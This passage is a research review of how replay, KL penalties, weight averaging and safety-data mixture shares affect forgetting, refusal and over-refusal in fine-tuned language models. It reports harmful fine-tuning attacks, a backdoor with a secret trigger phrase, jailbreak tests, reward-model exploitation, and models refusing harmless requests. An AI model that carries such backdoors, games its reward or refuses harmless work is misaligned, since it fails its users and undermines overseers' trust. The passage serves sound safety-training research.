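In Bethune and colleagues' runs, replay of up to 5% had little effect on loss in the new domain and sometimes helped, even though it left less room in each batch for new data. In fine-tuning on 900,000 tokens of Enron emails, a little replay lowered the loss on held-out emails, but too much raised it.

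Suhas Kotha and Percy Liang studied this benefit in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, using replay fractions from 25% to 87.5%. They trained models with 150 million parameters on 4 billion tokens in total, mostly from C4, a filtered collection of web pages. The target data was 4 million tokens from FineMath (mathematics), StarCoder (code) or Flan (instructions with answers). Each model trained first on C4 alone and then on target data, with or without more C4 text mixed in.

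They measured the benefit of replay as a gain in data efficiency. They trained reference models on 4 to 64 million target tokens and fitted a curve relating the number of target tokens to the loss on held-out target text. Inverting this curve gives the number of target tokens the reference method would need to reach a given loss. If ordinary fine-tuning reaches a loss equivalent to 5 million tokens and fine-tuning with replay reaches a loss equivalent to 10 million, replay has doubled data efficiency.

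The best replay fraction improved data efficiency for all three kinds of target data. The midtraining versions used a single learning-rate schedule for the whole run instead of restarting it for fine-tuning.

| Target data | Replay in fine-tuning | Replay in midtraining | Replay in midtraining, with some target data moved earlier if that helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan (instructions) | 1.87× | 2.06× | 4.80× |
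| FineMath (mathematics) | 1.49× | 1.85× | 2.49× |
| StarCoder (code) | 1.09× | 1.53× | 1.53× |

The first column compares replay with ordinary fine-tuning, and the other two compare it with midtraining without replay. Code gained least from replay in fine-tuning and tolerated the least replay. C4's filters remove pages that contain code, so code was also the target data least like the replayed text.

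These multiples can make the effect look larger than it is, because loss falls slowly as data increases. In Bethune and colleagues' fit for arXiv papers, doubling the fine-tuning data removes only about 7% of the loss that more data can reduce. The learning-rate schedule mattered more than replay in most of Kotha and Liang's comparisons. Switching from ordinary fine-tuning to midtraining, without replay, improved data efficiency by a factor of 9.92 for code, 6.37 for mathematics and 2.77 for instructions.

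Replay helped most when the model had seen none of the target data during the first stage. When Kotha and Liang moved 75% of the target data into that stage, replay no longer helped and sometimes raised the loss.

They suggest two reasons why replay can help. The training loss jumps at the start of fine-tuning, and replay makes the change of data less abrupt while giving the model more steps to recover. Replay may also reduce overfitting, which they illustrate with a linear regression that has 400 unknown coefficients. A first fit estimates the coefficients from plentiful data, and a second fit corrects them using a few noisy points from a slightly different source. With fewer than 400 new points, the second fit matches the noise as well as the signal, and its predictions can be worse than random guesses. Adding some of the original data to the second fit greatly reduces the error. A standard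 penalty on large coefficients worked even better in the regression, but weight decay, the closest equivalent in a language model, helped less than well-chosen replay.

Kotha and Liang then tested replay on Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion parameters. In one test, they trained the instruction-tuned version to navigate websites. Its accuracy was 32.86% without replay, and mixing in general instruction data improved this by up to 4.5%. The general data even worked better than demonstrations from another web-navigation dataset. The replayed data in this test resembled data from the model's previous training stage, not pretraining text.

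In the other test, which did use pretraining-style text, the researchers trained the base model on 200 million tokens of Basque, a language that makes up about 0.035% of a large web crawl. Replaying general web text raised accuracy on a Basque commonsense reasoning benchmark by up to 2%. Both gains are modest, but they suggest that replay also helps larger models and improves task performance as well as loss.

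Replay can also help a model retain a new skill through later fine-tuning. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) pretrained models on C4, trained them on music-related text or instruction following, and then fine-tuned them on something else. Models that replayed earlier data while learning the skill retained more of it than models that did not, when compared at the same loss on the final task. The largest model had about a billion parameters, and the researchers again measured the skills by loss.

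### The cost in training steps

If replay makes up a fraction p of the fine-tuning steps, keeping the same number of steps on the new data requires 1/(1 − p) times as many steps in total. A replay fraction of 1% adds about 1% to the run, 50% doubles it, and 87.5% makes it eight times as long. In their small-model experiments, Kotha and Liang avoided the extra computation by shortening pretraining, but a developer who starts from a finished model can't do that. Kotha and Liang consider the extra computation acceptable because fine-tuning usually takes little computation compared with pretraining.

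Abbes, Subbaraj and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*, compared using extra compute for replay with using it to train a larger model. Low replay rates were a better use of compute than a larger model, but high replay rates were a worse one. Their experiments continued pretraining on new text, which usually takes much longer than fine-tuning, so the extra compute that heavy replay requires matters more there than in fine-tuning.

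Papers also define the replay rate differently. Riemer and colleagues count replayed examples per fine-tuning example, so a rate of 1 means that half of the training examples are replayed. Each of their replayed examples fills the model's whole context window, the longest text it handles at once in training. If the fine-tuning examples are short, replay makes up far more than half of the tokens.

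### When the pretraining corpus is closed

Most developers who release a model's parameters do not release its training data, because some of it is proprietary and licensing or privacy rules may prevent its publication. Others who want to replay pretraining text therefore have to use a substitute dataset.

In the Basque test, Kotha and Liang used SlimPajama, a public collection of web text, in place of Llama's unreleased corpus. Riemer and colleagues used OpenWebText for the Qwen models, reasoning that most language models are trained on a large part of the web, so a random sample of web pages should resemble their training data. With this replay and a penalty on changes to the model's output probabilities, the models kept their general knowledge and still learned the new tasks.

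Text replayed as a substitute for the original pretraining data cannot preserve abilities it does not cover. For example, replaying English web text does little to preserve a model's Korean or its skill in a programming language that rarely appears on ordinary web pages.

When a model has already had instruction or safety training, replaying text that resembles only its pretraining data gives it little direct practice in following instructions or refusing dangerous requests. Riemer and colleagues started from such models and replayed OpenWebText, which has this problem. Kotha and Liang dealt with it in the web-navigation test by replaying instruction data, which was closer to the model's most recent training.

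### Applying these results to safety data

Neither Bethune and colleagues nor Kotha and Liang trained on refusals or measured safety. The case for replaying pretraining text during safety training depends on four premises:

1. Training on safety data makes a model forget general abilities.
2. Replaying pretraining text reduces that forgetting.
3. The model still learns to refuse harmful requests.
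4. Replay does not increase over-refusal, and may reduce it.

How much a model forgets during safety training probably depends on the size of the safety set and how unusual its text is. Two thousand examples of 200 tokens each make 400,000 tokens, near the bottom of the range that Bethune and colleagues tested. If that much safety data behaved like arXiv papers, it would raise the smallest model's pretraining loss by about 0.17 and the largest model's by about 0.013, before adding E. But it may behave quite differently, because the constants varied widely between domains and a set of short, similar refusals is unlike any of the twelve domains tested. Bethune and colleagues also stopped training at the lowest loss on the new text, whereas a developer may continue until the model refuses reliably.

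The evidence that replay would reduce this forgetting is stronger, since it did so in all twelve domains and at every model size. The amount needed is less certain. A replay fraction of 1% removed between 51% and 96% of the forgetting before E, depending on the domain, and nobody has published the corresponding constants for safety data.

The effect on learning to refuse is harder to predict. Replay left the loss on new text unchanged or lowered it, and Kotha and Liang's largest fine-tuning gains were on instruction data, the closest of their three sources to safety data. Replay also helped most when the new data was rare in pretraining, as refusals in a chat format probably are. But a model with a lower loss on sample refusals may still comply with a new harmful request that is disguised. Pretraining text also contains harmful material, and continuing to train on it could weaken the effect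 of the safety data.

*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) mixed safety data with several general instruction datasets and trained all of the model's parameters. Larger safety gains came with larger losses of general ability with every general dataset. OpenOrca, the dataset that best protected general ability, also improved safety less. Replaying pretraining text might involve the same trade-off, in which case choosing the replay fraction by pretraining loss alone could leave the model less safe.

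The premise about over-refusal has the least support. It assumes that replay keeps the model close to its original state, in which it rarely refused anything. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) tested general data in a similar role. Models trained on safety data and Alpaca, the general instruction set that Bianchi and colleagues used, still refused many harmless requests. The researchers got much better results by extracting the harmless cues that the model had learned to associate with refusal and using those as the benign training data.

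The benign prompts that reduced over-refusal for Gupta and colleagues also resembled the harmful ones. Web documents contain no requests for the model to answer, so it learns even less from them than from Alpaca about which requests to refuse. Replay may preserve the knowledge a model needs to answer helpfully without making it less likely to refuse.

No published study appears to have varied the share of pretraining text in supervised refusal training and measured the effect on safety. The closest studies replay either pretraining data during reinforcement learning, as in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023), or safety data during later training on another subject, as in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026).

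A direct test would train the same model on the same safety data at several replay fractions, from 0 to perhaps 50%, with the same number of passes over the safety data. Runs with more replay would take longer, so the test would also need a run of equal length with instruction data in place of the pretraining text. Measuring general ability, ASR and over-refusal in every run would show whether the fraction that best limits forgetting is also acceptable for safety.

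## Replay compared with penalties and weight averaging

Instead of using replay, a developer can limit forgetting by penalising the model for moving away from its starting point, or by averaging its weights from before and after safety training. Ouyang and colleagues compared replay with such a penalty when they trained InstructGPT in 2022. They used reinforcement learning and did not train the model to refuse harmful requests, so their results are more relevant to capability than to safety.

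### The PPO-ptx objective

The model writes answers y to prompts x, and PPO-ptx adjusts it to maximise

average of [r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) ÷ π₀(y | x))] + γ × average of log π(z).

Here π is the probability that the model being trained assigns to a text, π₀ is the probability that the starting model assigns to it, and z is a passage of pretraining text.

- The reward, r(x, y), is the reward model's score for the answer.
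- The term with β is the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved. Ouyang and colleagues set β to 0.02. If the model gives an answer ten times the probability that the starting model gave it, the penalty is 0.02 × 2.3, or about 0.05 units of reward.
- The term with γ is the pretraining term, and raising it lowers the next-token loss on pretraining text. The researchers set γ to 27.8. Setting it to zero gives ordinary PPO with a penalty.

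The researchers used eight pretraining examples for each answer the model wrote, or about 2 million examples for 256,000 answers. The γ of 27.8 does not give the share of training that comes from pretraining text, because rewards and log probabilities are on different scales.

With the coefficient γ held constant, using more pretraining examples per answer gives a less noisy estimate of the pretraining gradient without giving it more weight. With four examples per answer, pretraining loss often rose during training. In preliminary tests, 32 per answer led to better human ratings but made training take several times longer. The researchers compromised on eight per answer, which doubled the training time.

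They also mixed pretraining data into the supervised stage before reinforcement learning, trying shares of 0%, 10% and 50%. Human raters scored the final model highest with 10%, although the share made little difference.

### What replay restored

The table shows how much replay reversed the losses in reading comprehension (SQuADv2 and DROP), commonsense completion (HellaSwag) and French-to-English translation. The scores are for the 175-billion-parameter models, with a few solved examples in the prompt. The last column gives the share of lost points that replay recovered.

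| Benchmark | GPT-3 | PPO without replay | PPO-ptx | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 | All |
| DROP | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 | 74% |
| Translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 | 76% |
| HellaSwag | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 | More than all |

Replay recovered less when the prompt contained no solved examples. It recovered 78% of the loss on SQuADv2 and 69% on translation, but only 15% on DROP. A model trained on demonstrations alone scored 15.8 on DROP, close to PPO-ptx's 15.2 and well below GPT-3's 27.5, which suggests that much of this loss came from learning to answer like an assistant. DROP compares the wording of an answer with a short reference answer, so a model that replies in full sentences can lose points even if its answer is correct.

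When the researchers added replay, the scores recovered and human raters' preferences did not change much, so replay did not noticeably reduce answer quality.

### Raising the penalty instead

A stronger penalty is simpler than replay because it needs no pretraining data, but it worked less well when Ouyang and colleagues tested it on a 1.3-billion-parameter model. They turned off replay by setting γ to zero, used the pretrained GPT model as the reference, and raised the penalty coefficient β as far as 2.0, a hundred times its usual value. The model still did worse than GPT-3 on SQuADv2 and DROP, and its reward on held-out prompts fell sharply. With replay and a γ of 20 or more, a model of the same size recovered its losses on both tests.

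The likely reason is that the penalty compared the two models only on answers to customers' prompts, while most of the forgetting could occur on other kinds of text. A penalty measured on general text might still work, but it would need a sample of that text, as replay does.

The penalty was still useful alongside replay. When the researchers kept the pretraining term and varied the penalty coefficient β, human ratings were poor at 0 and 2 and best at about 0.01 to 0.02. The penalty's main purpose was to stop the model from exploiting errors in the reward model, a problem that replaying web text does not address.

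### How the three methods differ

Replay keeps the model's performance on old data near its earlier level. The parameters and the outputs on other prompts can change freely, as long as the loss on the replayed text stays low. A penalty on outputs keeps the model's answers near those of a reference model on the prompts where the developer measures the difference, while a penalty on weights keeps the parameters themselves near their old values. Averaging starts after training has finished. The developer takes the old weights θ₀ and the new weights θ and uses

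(1 − α)θ₀ + αθ,

so the final model lies on a straight line between them.

Suppose a model writes good Korean and refuses a certain harmful English request only 1% of the time. Training on English safety data raises the refusal rate to 99% but damages the model's Korean.

Replaying text that includes Korean would counteract the damage directly. It would have little direct effect on the English refusal, because the replayed text does not contain that request.

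A penalty on answers to the English prompts would not measure the damage to Korean, but it would discourage refusal, because the starting model usually complied. If refusing earns one more unit of reward than complying, the ideal solution under a KL penalty multiplies the starting odds of refusal by e^(1/β). With β at 0.02, that factor is e^50, so the model almost always refuses. With β at 2, the factor is about 1.65, so a 1% refusal rate rises only to 1.6%.

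Averaging needs no Korean text, but it moves every weight back towards its old value, including the weights that produce refusals. If the log-odds of refusal changed linearly with α, a model halfway between the old and new models would refuse 50% of the time, and one with α at 0.2 would refuse 6% of the time. Real networks do not change this evenly, so a developer has to measure both abilities at each value of α.

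### Where averaging did better than replay

*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* compares a wider range of methods on OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model whose pretraining data is public. The researchers first trained it on conversations, then on a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. Their main method was rejection sampling, in which the model generated 32 answers to each prompt, a reward model selected the best, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on the selected answers.

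As the reward rose, reading comprehension and translation got steadily worse, while scores on commonsense questions rose at first and then fell. Stopping early would therefore have protected some abilities more than others.

To test the remedies, the researchers saved the best answers from a full run and fine-tuned the starting model on them again, adding one remedy at a time. The replay experiment therefore resembled the supervised mixing described earlier, although the answers came from a reward-guided process. The researchers used between 0.25 and 4 times as much pretraining data as alignment data, so replay made up 20% to 80% of the mix.

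Each remedy has a setting that trades reward against benchmark scores. The researchers plotted the results for many settings and compared the resulting curves. A method is better if it gives higher benchmark scores at the same reward. By this test, averaging beat nearly all the methods that needed no pretraining data:

- stopping early
- penalties on changes to the weights
- a penalty on changes to the outputs
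- low-rank adaptation
- a moving average of the weights during training.

In a separate test with PPO, weight averaging also gave a better trade-off than KL penalties of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. Larger KL penalties reduced forgetting somewhat, consistent with the partial benefit Ouyang and colleagues saw.

Replay did better than averaging on reading comprehension but worse on commonsense questions and translation. The researchers suggest that the replayed sample was too small to cover every ability. At the highest setting it held 1.6 billion tokens, or about 0.13% of the 1.2-trillion-token corpus (the paper gives lower figures, which do not match its own token counts). The small sample could explain the translation result if the corpus contains little parallel French and English text. It explains the commonsense result less convincingly, since ordinary web pages should contain plenty of relevant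 material. Bethune and colleagues also found that a much smaller replayed sample removed most of the forgetting that replay could affect, but they measured loss, not test scores.

### Why averaging might work

The researchers explain averaging with a simplified model in which a classifier relies on many weak features, each of which sometimes fails. If two classifiers perform similar tasks using different features, their average can draw on both sets and is less likely to fail. The benefit shrinks when the tasks are unrelated or when both classifiers already use the same features.

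This suggests averaging should help most in a network's early layers, which represent basic word properties that many tasks share. The researchers split OpenLLaMA's 26 layers into three groups and averaged one group at a time. Averaging only the first eight layers improved both reward and benchmark scores, as the explanation predicts. But the mathematics describes a classifier with a single layer of features, so the experiment is stronger evidence for the method than for the explanation.

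They then developed a version that chooses a separate α for each group of layers while keeping the average α fixed. On Zephyr-7B-β, an open chat model, the gains were small. The win rate against GPT-4 rose from 8.10% to 9.32%, reading comprehension from 37.5 to 38.9 and translation from 36.6 to 37.2. In the OpenLLaMA tests, dividing the layers into six or nine groups instead of three gave a slightly worse trade-off, probably because the extra settings overfitted the reward.

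The researchers recommend an α of 0.2, which reduced forgetting in their tests without lowering reward. Under their formula, 80% of the weight then goes to the model from before reinforcement learning. It is surprising that so little of the new model would keep the reward, so the definition of α in the code is worth checking before copying the recipe.

These results do not show that averaging preserves refusals. The training data covered harmlessness, but the researchers measured alignment by a reward score and helpfulness ratings, and did not report ASR or over-refusal. An averaged model could keep a high reward on ordinary requests while complying more often with harmful ones.

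### Comparing the methods at equal cost

The comparison in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* used more computation for replay than for weight averaging. At the highest replay setting, the model trained on five times as many tokens as it would have without replay, while averaging required no extra training, only tests of several values of α. Replay still did worse on two of the three kinds of benchmark, so a comparison with equal computation would probably not favour it more.

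A penalty on outputs takes less computation than heavy replay. The reference model must compute its own probabilities for every training example. In supervised training this adds about a third to the computation, because calculating gradients takes roughly twice as much work as running the model forward. If the dataset is small, a developer can run the reference model over it once and store the results.

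A fair test would give every method the same total number of training tokens. One run could use pretraining text for half its tokens, while another could train only on safety and instruction data and then average its weights with the starting model's. Abbes and colleagues accounted for compute in their comparison, but they didn't include averaging or a penalty.

The methods can be combined. PPO-ptx and Riemer and colleagues' experiments both used replay with a penalty. A developer could also average the weights after a run with replay, since averaging does not depend on how the new model was trained.

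### Changing the penalty during training

A fixed penalty restrains useful and harmful changes equally. *Learning to Stay Safe* (Goel, Maji and Mazumder, 2026) instead varies the penalty according to an estimate of how risky the current training batch is. The method is designed to preserve a model's existing safety during fine-tuning on new data, rather than its general ability during safety training.

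Their loss at training step t is

(1 − βₜ) × loss on the new data + βₜ × KL divergence from the starting model,

with

βₜ = β_min + (β_max − β_min) × sₜ.

The risk estimate sₜ runs from 0 to 1. With β_min = 0.1 and β_max = 0.9, for example, training would put 90% of the weight on learning the new data when sₜ = 0, and 90% on staying near the starting model when sₜ = 1.

Goel and colleagues obtain the estimate in two ways. One uses a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations before the model writes an answer. The other uses a separate language model to judge how harmful the answers are from both the starting model and the model in training. The classifier needs much less compute, but the judge can account for the content of the answer.

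In one study, researchers fine-tuned five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 300 harmful requests paired with harmful answers, for 20 passes. The attack success rate rose to about 97% with ordinary fine-tuning. It finished between 4.3% and 14.0% with constrained fine-tuning, which uses fixed regularisation, and between 1.7% and 9.1% with the adaptive penalty. Most of the protection therefore came from constraining the model at all, and adapting the penalty added a smaller improvement. On Llama-3.2-3B, both methods finished at 6.7%.

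In another test, the researchers trained the models to call themselves completely obedient agents. For Llama-3.2-3B, the adaptive penalty did worse than constrained fine-tuning, with an ASR of 3.5% compared with 1.0%.

A third experiment shows a possible difficulty in using the adaptive penalty for safety training. The training data paired 150 harmful requests with refusals, and another 150 that contained a secret phrase with harmful answers. For Qwen2.5-7B, ASR with the phrase was 93.3% after ordinary fine-tuning and 13.0% with the adaptive penalty. On harmful requests without the phrase, however, ordinary fine-tuning reduced ASR from 17.0% to 3.3%, while the adaptive penalty reduced it only to 12.3%. The smaller Qwen model showed the same pattern.

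One explanation is that the penalty also held the models near their original rate of compliance. Safety data consists largely of harmful requests, so a classifier that flags such requests would raise the penalty on the examples meant to teach refusal. A developer using the method for safety training would need a risk estimate that accounts for the desired answer, or a reference model that already refuses reliably.

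### Replaying harmful pretraining text

Web text contains insults, false claims and instructions for causing harm, so replaying it might bring back behaviour that safety training was meant to remove. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge this possibility when they discuss PPO-ptx.

Their tests offer some evidence of how replay affects toxicity. They gave models the beginnings of sentences from the web and used an automatic tool to score the toxicity of the continuations. When the prompt didn't ask for a respectful continuation, PPO models scored between 0.213 and 0.228, depending on size. Replay raised the scores to between 0.227 and 0.234, within 0.003 of GPT-3's score at each size. When the prompt did ask for a respectful continuation, replay lowered toxicity for the smallest and largest models and raised it for the middle one. Any increase in toxicity was therefore small and depended on the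 prompt.

More worryingly, replay lowered the share of answers rated true on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with misconceptions. This happened at every model size and with all three kinds of prompt. With a standard question-and-answer prompt, an automatic scorer rated 75.5% of the largest PPO model's answers true without replay and 71.2% with it. For the smallest model, the rate fell from 54.6% to 29.7%, slightly below GPT-3's 31.2%.

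The researchers note that the automatic scorer overstated the gains of their PPO models, so it exaggerates the contrast by an unknown amount. It can also give evasive answers credit for being true. Replay lowered the rate of answers that were both true and informative in seven of the nine comparisons and raised it in two. Human raters placed the replay version of the smallest model slightly below GPT-3 of the same size, which supports the result for that model.

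Replay could also reverse unwanted changes. On a test of gender stereotypes about occupations, PPO made the models more certain when choosing between "he" and "she", which counts as more bias on this test. Replay brought the scores back to about GPT-3's level. It seems to have moved the models towards their pretrained behaviour in general, whether or not that behaviour was desirable.

None of these tests measured refusal. Measuring the risk for safety training would require comparing ASR after replaying filtered and unfiltered text.

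Ouyang and colleagues suggested filtering toxic content out of the replayed text, or adding synthetic instructions to it, but did not test either. They cite Ngo and colleagues, who removed documents that a language model associated with a set of offensive phrases. Models trained on the remaining text produced less harmful output but were slightly worse at predicting text. Ouyang and colleagues also cite evidence that efforts to reduce toxicity can make models worse at handling text from under-represented groups, because the data links those groups with abusive language. A developer who filters replay data would therefore need to check what else the filter removes.

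## How large a share of the fine-tuning mixture should be safety data

Replay, penalties and averaging mainly protect a model's existing capabilities. The safety fraction, s, more directly affects how often the model refuses. Developers have reported high refusal or safety scores when safety data made up 5%, 12% and even 100% of the fine-tuning data, so the share alone predicts little. The kinds of request in the safety data, the size of the model and the length of training also change the result. The shares below are percentages of examples, not tokens.

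### Adding safety data to Llama 2

Meta's *Llama 2* paper (2023) reports an early experiment on the share of safety data. Every run used about 900,000 helpfulness examples and added between 0% and 100% of a safety set of about 100,000 examples, so safety data made up at most about 10% of the mixture.

| Part of the safety set used | Safety examples | Share of the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0% |
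| 1% | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10% | 10,000 | 1.1% |
| 25% | 25,000 | 2.7% |
| 50% | 50,000 | 5.3% |
| 100% | 100,000 | 10% |

The researchers fine-tuned the pretrained model for two passes over each mixture. They describe the experiment as part of RLHF but refer to their supervised procedure for details, so the exact training method is unclear.

Two reward models then scored the answers, one for safety and one for helpfulness. As the amount of safety data increased, the average safety score rose substantially and the least safe answers gradually disappeared, while the average helpfulness score stayed about the same. The researchers suspect that 900,000 helpfulness examples were enough to keep helpfulness from falling, so a developer with much less general data may get a different result.

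Over-refusal increased. It was still very rare on the ordinary helpfulness test set, where it rose from one refusal to eight, or from 0.006% to about 0.05%. Refusals rose from 15% to 27%, or from about 32 prompts to 57, on a set of 210 harmless prompts chosen because they look dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas crack", a sweet.

Some published answers illustrate the change. When a user asked for jokes for a comedy roast, the model wrote them with safety data at 1.1% of the mixture. At 2.7% it began with a refusal and then offered milder jokes, and at 5.3% it offered none. Another user asked the model to play a woman with strong opinions about pizza, and invited her out for a slice. With safety data at 10%, the model turned down the invitation as unprofessional. This answer scored 0.04 for helpfulness, compared with 0.81 for the answer at 5.3%. Its safety score was higher,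 at 0.70 compared with 0.44, so a higher safety score can come from refusing something harmless.

### Mixtures with 0%, 15% and 100% safety data

In *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) tested a wider range of shares, training Aya 23 8B, an open multilingual model, in six languages. The total size of the mixture varied with the share.

| Mixture | Safety examples | General examples | Total |
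|---|---|---|---|
| 0% safety | 0 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| 15% safety | 5,457 | 30,000 | 35,457 |
| 100% safety | 5,457 | 0 | 5,457 |

The 15% and 100% mixtures have the same number of safety examples, so comparing them shows the effect of adding 30,000 general examples. Comparing the 0% and 15% mixtures doesn't isolate the effect of adding safety data either, because the 0% mixture has twice as much general data.

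The researchers give most of their results for the 15% mixture. Supervised fine-tuning on it reduced harmful answers from 31.3% to 13.6%. On ordinary prompts, GPT-4 preferred the new model's answers 67% of the time and the original's 27%. Translation got worse, with scores falling from 32.3 to 29.5 out of English and 37.8 to 32.5 into English. The researchers attribute this to a lack of translation examples in the training data.

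The researchers expected training on safety data alone to damage general performance, but they report win rates only for the 15% mixture. They did not measure over-refusal. On a sample of the fine-tuned model's answers, GPT-4 judged harm more leniently than native speakers did, rating 11.2% harmful compared with their 25.6%.

### Model size in Llama 3

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) compares the rates of unsafe answers and false refusals in models trained on many mixtures of safety and helpfulness data. The 8-billion-parameter model needed a larger share of safety data than the 70-billion-parameter model to become about as safe. The larger model was also better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones that resembled them, so it could become safe with fewer false refusals. Meta's researchers therefore used different mixtures for different model sizes.

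They published no shares, and their benchmarks are internal, so other developers can use only the general finding that larger models need a smaller share of safety data. If that holds more widely, a developer who finds the best share on a small model and applies it to a large one will probably include more safety data than necessary.

### Open recipes

The Allen Institute for AI's supervised fine-tuning mixture in *Tulu 3* (2024) has 939,344 prompts, of which 110,983, or 11.8%, are in the category of safety and non-compliance. Refusals of harmful requests make up less than 11.8% of the mixture, because the category also includes harmless requests and, from a dataset called CoCoNot, requests that a model should not simply comply with for other reasons, such as missing information.

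*Tulu 3* also includes an experiment without the safety data and describes safety as "orthogonal" to other skills. This supports including the data but doesn't show whether 3% or 6% would have worked as well.

In the institute's next recipe, *Olmo 3* (2025), CoCoNot's share of the supervised examples fell to 0.5%, from 1.2% in *Tulu 3*. The number of CoCoNot examples barely changed, at 10,957, but the rest of the mixture grew, bringing the total to about 2.1 million. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces the composition of the Olmo 3 mixture, from which these figures are taken.

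Small trials can misrepresent a dataset's share for the same reason. Olmo 3 used a base of 100,000 examples in its mixing experiments. Adding 10,000 safety examples to that base would give them a 9% share, but they would make up only 0.5% of the final mixture.

The released model's safety also depends on the training that follows supervised fine-tuning, not only on the share of safety data in the fine-tuning mixture. The 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model averaged 93.1 on six safety tests after supervised fine-tuning. Its average fell to 87.2 after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, and to 85.5 after reinforcement learning.

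*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports a similar pattern for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models. On the AILuminate benchmark, the base model gave unsafe answers 35.4% of the time. For the version that answers directly, the rate was 4.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 9.8% at the end of training. For the version that reasons before answering, it rose from 13.8% to 15.3% between the same two points. The two versions had different training data and objectives, so comparing them cannot show whether reasoning makes a model less safe.

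### Studies that vary the share

Smaller studies from 2026 vary the mixture more systematically. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) fine-tuned several models on refusals of harmful requests mixed with benign examples. When the share of refusals in the mixture was cut from 30% to 5%, the Arabic model ALLaM still refused 92.4% of harmful prompts, down from 94.7%, and its refusals of benign prompts fell from 28.1% to 17.7%. A 5% share was too small for another Arabic model, Fanar, which refused only 79.0% of harmful prompts.

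The same researchers trained five models on refusals alone. Three refused more than 80% of benign prompts within 10 training steps, and the other two did so within 30. The refusal rate on harmful prompts reached its maximum within a few steps, so further training mainly made the models refuse more benign prompts.

*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes a one-billion-parameter model for Brazilian Portuguese whose safety training combined refusals, helpful answers to benign requests and general data. At one point, the developers raised the number of harmful seed prompts from 50 to 465 without adding general data. The share of general data in the mixture fell from about 49% to 10.6%, and over-refusal nearly doubled.

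The developers then varied only the share of general data, from 10% to 60%, and recommend 40%. At that share, the model answered 93.8% of harmful prompts safely and refused 8.8% of harmless ones. These figures match 15 of 16 harmful prompts and 3 of 34 harmless ones, so one different answer to a harmful prompt would change the safety score by about six percentage points. They acknowledge that a test of this size cannot distinguish between 30%, 40% and 50%.

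### One thousand examples for reasoning models

Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, and safety data for them usually includes thinking as well as answers. *STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 1,000 carefully selected examples could make these models safe.

The researchers collected about 530,000 harmful requests from 18 sources and removed duplicates, which left about 41,000. They gave each request and a written safety policy to DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, which produced its reasoning and an answer. GPT-4o then rated every example on safety, use of the relevant policy and soundness of reasoning. Only 2,368 examples got full marks on all three. The researchers chose 1,000 of these that covered a range of sources and types of harm.

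After fine-tuning, the average share of safe answers on four tests rose by 40 percentage points across five smaller models, which had 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Their average score on five tests of mathematics, coding, science and general knowledge fell by 1.1 points, although the largest model's score rose by 1.3.

The researchers also compared STAR-1 with SafeChain, an earlier set of 40,000 safety examples with reasoning. The table shows average scores for two of the models. The "medium-rated" examples came from the same process as STAR-1, but GPT-4o rated them lower.

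| Training data | Safety, 1.5B | Reasoning, 1.5B | Safety, 7B | Reasoning, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.8 | 44.2 | 45.4 | 60.4 |
| SafeChain, 1,000 at random | 66.1 | 41.3 | 67.1 | 60.6 |
| SafeChain, all 40,000 | 71.3 | 40.0 | 70.6 | 59.7 |
| Medium-rated, 1,000 | 76.0 | 41.6 | 83.9 | 57.7 |
| STAR-1, 1,000 | 90.3 | 43.0 | 93.3 | 57.4 |

Using forty times as much SafeChain data raised safety by only 5.2 points for the smaller model and 3.5 for the larger. Replacing the medium-rated examples with STAR-1's raised safety by 14.3 and 9.4 points, without adding data.

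STAR-1 preserved more of the smaller model's reasoning ability than the full SafeChain set did, but less of the larger model's. Some of the larger model's loss could be due to chance, because 1.3 of the 3.0 points it lost on average came from answering two fewer of the 30 questions on a mathematics competition.

STAR-1 is evidence that a small number of safety examples can be enough, but not that a small share can, because safety data made up 100% of its fine-tuning mixture. The run was also very short, at about 39 steps (five passes over 1,000 examples in batches of 128), which may be why the models forgot so little without replay.

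### Is a small fraction enough?

Several results suggest that a small share of safety data is enough. Harmfulness fell substantially in Bianchi and colleagues' experiment when safety data was less than 5% of the mixture, and ALLaM kept nearly all its refusals of harmful prompts at 5%. But these results apply to other models only if the requests a model receives in use resemble those in its training, the safety data is clean and varied, and the researchers measured over-refusal and kept the training budget constant as they changed the share.

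Tests often resemble the training data more closely than real use does. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) introduced the WildJailbreak collection and added it to general instruction data. The resulting 7-billion-parameter model complied with 1.7% of WildJailbreak's own harmful test prompts, but failed to refuse 13.2% of prompts on a separate jailbreak test. The second test may be harder, but a developer who saw only the first result would probably overestimate the model's safety.

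STAR-1's advantage over the full SafeChain set also depends on the test. It was 28 to 34 points on two standard lists of harmful requests, but on WildChat, which contains real conversations, it was only 1.6 points for the smaller model and 4.1 for the larger. Some of STAR-1's requests came from other safety benchmarks, so they may resemble the standard lists more than they resemble real conversations.

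Removing copied prompts only partly solves this problem. Tulu 3 removed training prompts that shared long runs of words with its tests, but this method misses new prompts that use the same style of attack in different words.

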